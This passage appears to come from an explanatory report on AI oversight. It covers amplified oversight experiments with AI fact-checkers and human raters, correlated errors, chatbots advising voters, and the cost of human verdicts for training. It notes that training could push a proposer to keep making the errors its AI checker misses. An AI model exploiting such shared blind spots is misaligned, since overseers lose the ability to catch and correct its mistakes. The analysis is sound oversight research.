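A separate AI system could check the plan and pass its findings to the raters. Researchers call this amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may know more than they do. The argument for it is that people and AI make different mistakes, so combining their judgments well can produce more accurate verdicts than either alone.

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common answer was its verdict, and the share of attempts that gave that answer was its confidence. The researchers also hired 475 people online, without requiring fact-checking skills.

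| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of about five people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Adding people helped much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Five independent raters, each right 75.1% of the time, would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, so the raters evidently got many of the same sentences wrong.

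People helped because they were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. They were right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Letting people decide them corrected about 30 verdicts overall. The researchers chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

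People relied on the assistant too much when it showed them its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations helped them when the assistant was right and didn't make them less accurate when it was wrong. Parrish and colleagues similarly found that extracts helped judges but arguments didn't. As raters got better at the task with practice, however, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate.

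Such gains are not typical. A review of 106 experiments, which both the Microsoft and DeepMind researchers cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues also describe an AI that critiques computer code, which outperformed individual people but was no more accurate with a person's help.

The main objection is that the helper and the proposer may share faults. Suppose a system's plans contain 100 false statements, and a helper with unrelated weaknesses misses 10% of them, leaving 10. If half of the false statements instead come from a mistaken belief that the helper shares, it misses all 50 of those and 10% of the rest, leaving 55. Training could make this worse, because the proposer would lose points for the errors the helper catches and keep making the ones it misses.

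Asking people to judge only the uncertain cases doesn't solve this. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, 125 of them on sentences where it was confident. The combined system never sent those sentences to people. To find such mistakes, a developer would also have to send people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

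In California's 2026 primary, voters used chatbots to research candidates and measures. Some found that this saved time, while others found serious mistakes. One user reported that only about half of a chatbot's account of a candidate's record was correct, and that it had invented bill numbers. These anecdotes can't show how often chatbots mislead voters, especially on ballot measures. To find out, researchers could randomly assign voters to use a chatbot or an official guide, then test their knowledge of the same measure.

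A chatbot that a voter chooses has one advantage over the AI system's own explanation, because the measure's sponsor doesn't control it. But a company still controls it, and the voter can't easily tell whether the chatbot's training favours one side. She also has to describe her values to the chatbot, and it may give too much weight to whatever she happens to mention.

Even a fairly accurate chatbot could make the majority vote less accurate if many people follow it. As Condorcet's theorem predicts, 1,000 residents who judge the reservoir independently, and are each right 55% of the time, almost always produce a correct majority. If 400 of them instead follow the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, the residents' average accuracy rises from 55% to 69%. But those 400 now vote as a block that nearly always decides the result, so the majority is right only about 90% of the time.

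Real residents' errors are never fully independent, so the actual loss would be smaller, and a good chatbot could improve the verdict of residents who already shared a mistake. The danger is greatest when the chatbot and the system that wrote the plan are versions of the same model. Residents might then think they were getting a second opinion when both systems could miss the same problems.

### Careful verdicts are too slow for training

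Training an AI system takes far more verdicts than any of these methods could supply directly. The table shows the estimated human work needed to judge 25,600 proposals, the number estimated earlier for one typical training run. The estimates assume that a panel of 20 people meets for the legal minimum of 24 hours, and that one person spends ten minutes on each debate. The last row uses the speed and number of human raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

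| Method | Work for one verdict | Work for 25,600 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panel | 480 hours | 12.3 million hours |
| Debate with one judge | 10 minutes | 4,300 hours |
| Fact-check of one sentence by 5.5 people on average | 13 minutes | 5,600 hours |

A company could afford the debates, but ten minutes is very little time for a complicated plan. Checking every sentence of a long plan would take many times longer than the estimate in the last row. Panels for every proposal would need about 6,000 people working full-time for a year.

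A cheaper approach is to have panels study a small sample of plans and train a model to predict their verdicts on the rest. This works well for estimating an average. Suppose the model predicts that panels would approve 70% of 10,000 plans. The developer sends a random sample of 100 to real panels. The model predicts approval for 70 of them, but the panels approve only 55. The developer can conclude that panels would approve about 55% of all the plans, give or take 10 points.

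Training is harder because each plan needs its own score. The sample shows that the model approves too many plans, but not which of the other 9,900 the model got wrong. More panels would help the developer find a pattern in the errors, such as the model overrating plans with long lists of citations.

The model also inherits the panels' mistakes. If no panelist or expert ever asks about the rock under a reservoir, the model will learn to approve reservoirs on leaking rock. It loses the benefit panelists get from questioning an engineer and hearing from opponents, because it has only the text of the plan. If two plans look identical on paper and a panel would reject one after questioning its engineer, the model has to give both the same score.

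Like Meta's reward models, this one would become less accurate as training changed the plans, so the developer would need new panels regularly. Ten rounds of 100 panels would take 480,000 hours, or about 240 people working full-time for a year.
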